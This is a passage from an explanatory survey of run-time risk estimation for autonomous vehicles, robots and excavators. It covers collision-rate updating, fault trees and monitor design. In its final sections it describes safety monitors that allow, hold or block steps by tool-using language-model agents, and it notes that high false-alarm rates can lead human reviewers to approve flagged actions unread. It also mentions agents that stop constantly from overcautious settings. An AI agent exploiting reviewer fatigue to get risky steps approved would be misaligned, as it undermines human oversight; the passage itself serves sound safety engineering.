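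In 608 test runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The updated rates fitted the collision counts better than a fixed rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better). This is a demanding comparison because the fixed rate was the average from the same runs, and no other constant would have fitted them better.

The estimates were less accurate at the extremes. A line fitted to all the runs gives about 1.8 observed collisions per minute where the system predicted 3. A line fitted to the runs with predictions up to 1 gives 0.33 observed where the system predicted 0.2. The second error is the worrying one because the system underestimates risk in quiet conditions, which breaks the rule that estimates should be exact or pessimistic.

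The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 2.7 metres in the extra time. Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When a thruster lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

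These experiments support run-time updating where accidents are frequent. A car that crashes almost once a minute provides plenty of data, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that mature systems would need sampling aimed at rare failures. Their system estimates the accident rate under present conditions, so a planning agent would have to supply the conditions it predicts will follow each action.

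### Later run-time methods

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that software that adapts itself during operation has mostly made decisions without risk estimates. One exception is a 2017 system by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde for dispatching ambulances. It monitors how often basic obstacles occur, propagates these rates up through trees to the main goals, and switches countermeasures when a goal is at risk.

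In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) turn a fault tree for a self-parking car into a Bayesian network. The network uses the current weather, light and speed to estimate how reliable the car's object detector is. The system is a proof of concept, but it shows how a builder could reuse a fault tree from the design stage with live data.

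A network can react only to problems that appear in its inputs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated vehicles that follow a leader and read speed-limit signs. Without a check on the sign reader, the network gave "fully safe" a probability of 0.42 whether the reader was right or had misread a sign in a way that made the speed seem legal. They added a monitor that compares each image with the training images for the predicted sign. When the monitor flagged an image, the probability of "critical failure" rose from 0.04 to between 0.42 and 0.54, and the vehicle switched to a cautious mode. The monitor also flagged some correctly read signs and missed some errors.

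Designers must also choose how quickly new evidence should change an estimate. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) study a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing, a success rate of 95.66%. Their monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the nearby cones. Adding three violations and seven good frames to the test counts would lower the rate only to 95.55%. Their rule instead cuts confidence immediately after a violation and restores it slowly.

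The quick penalty is a good reason to slow down, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability and should not go into a fault tree. For the fault tree, the agent can update its probabilities from the counts, as Denney and Pai did in 2024. Herd and Heinemann's simulator also has the position of every cone, but on a real road the system needs another source of information to detect that it missed one.

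Similar monitors now exist for language-model agents that use software tools. *ProbGuard* (2025) models such an agent as moving between states with certain probabilities. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores both the immediate hazard of a proposed step and the risk that has built up over the task, then allows, holds or blocks the step. The cumulative score can catch a series of steps that each look harmless.

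### Warning signs in the logs

A risk score that never changes usually means an input is stuck or missing. The excavator's toppling score should rise on steep ground and fall on level ground. If it stays the same all day on a hilly site, the tilt sensor may be stuck, or the software may be replacing missing readings with a default value. A builder can test for this by feeding in a known dangerous state each morning and checking that the score rises.

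Near misses on moves scored as low risk should be counted before anyone concludes that the scorer is wrong, because an event with a 1% probability should still happen about once in 100 moves. If the agent predicted a 1% chance of rocking on each of 1,000 moves, about 10 cases of rocking are normal, but 25 are strong evidence of an error. Somewhat more than the predicted number is likely even when the model is right on average, since the agent tends to pick moves whose risk it underestimates. The near-miss records should also come from a separate source, such as a site camera, because if the scorer's own tilt sensor reads low, the scorer will miss both the danger and the near miss.

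An agent may stop constantly because its safety weight is too high, as in the simulations by Seward and colleagues, because its estimate of sensor error is too high, or because its scorer flags almost everything. The log should record how often a scan changed the agent's next move. If scans almost never change it, the time spent on them is wasted.

False alarms are a large problem for software agents too. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares several risk scorers on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. Sentinel missed only 5% of the risky cases but flagged 90% of the harmless ones. The paper's own method missed 4% and flagged 37%. Even at that rate, if one action in 100 is risky, a reviewer would see about 38 false alarms for every real one, and might soon start approving the flagged actions without reading them.
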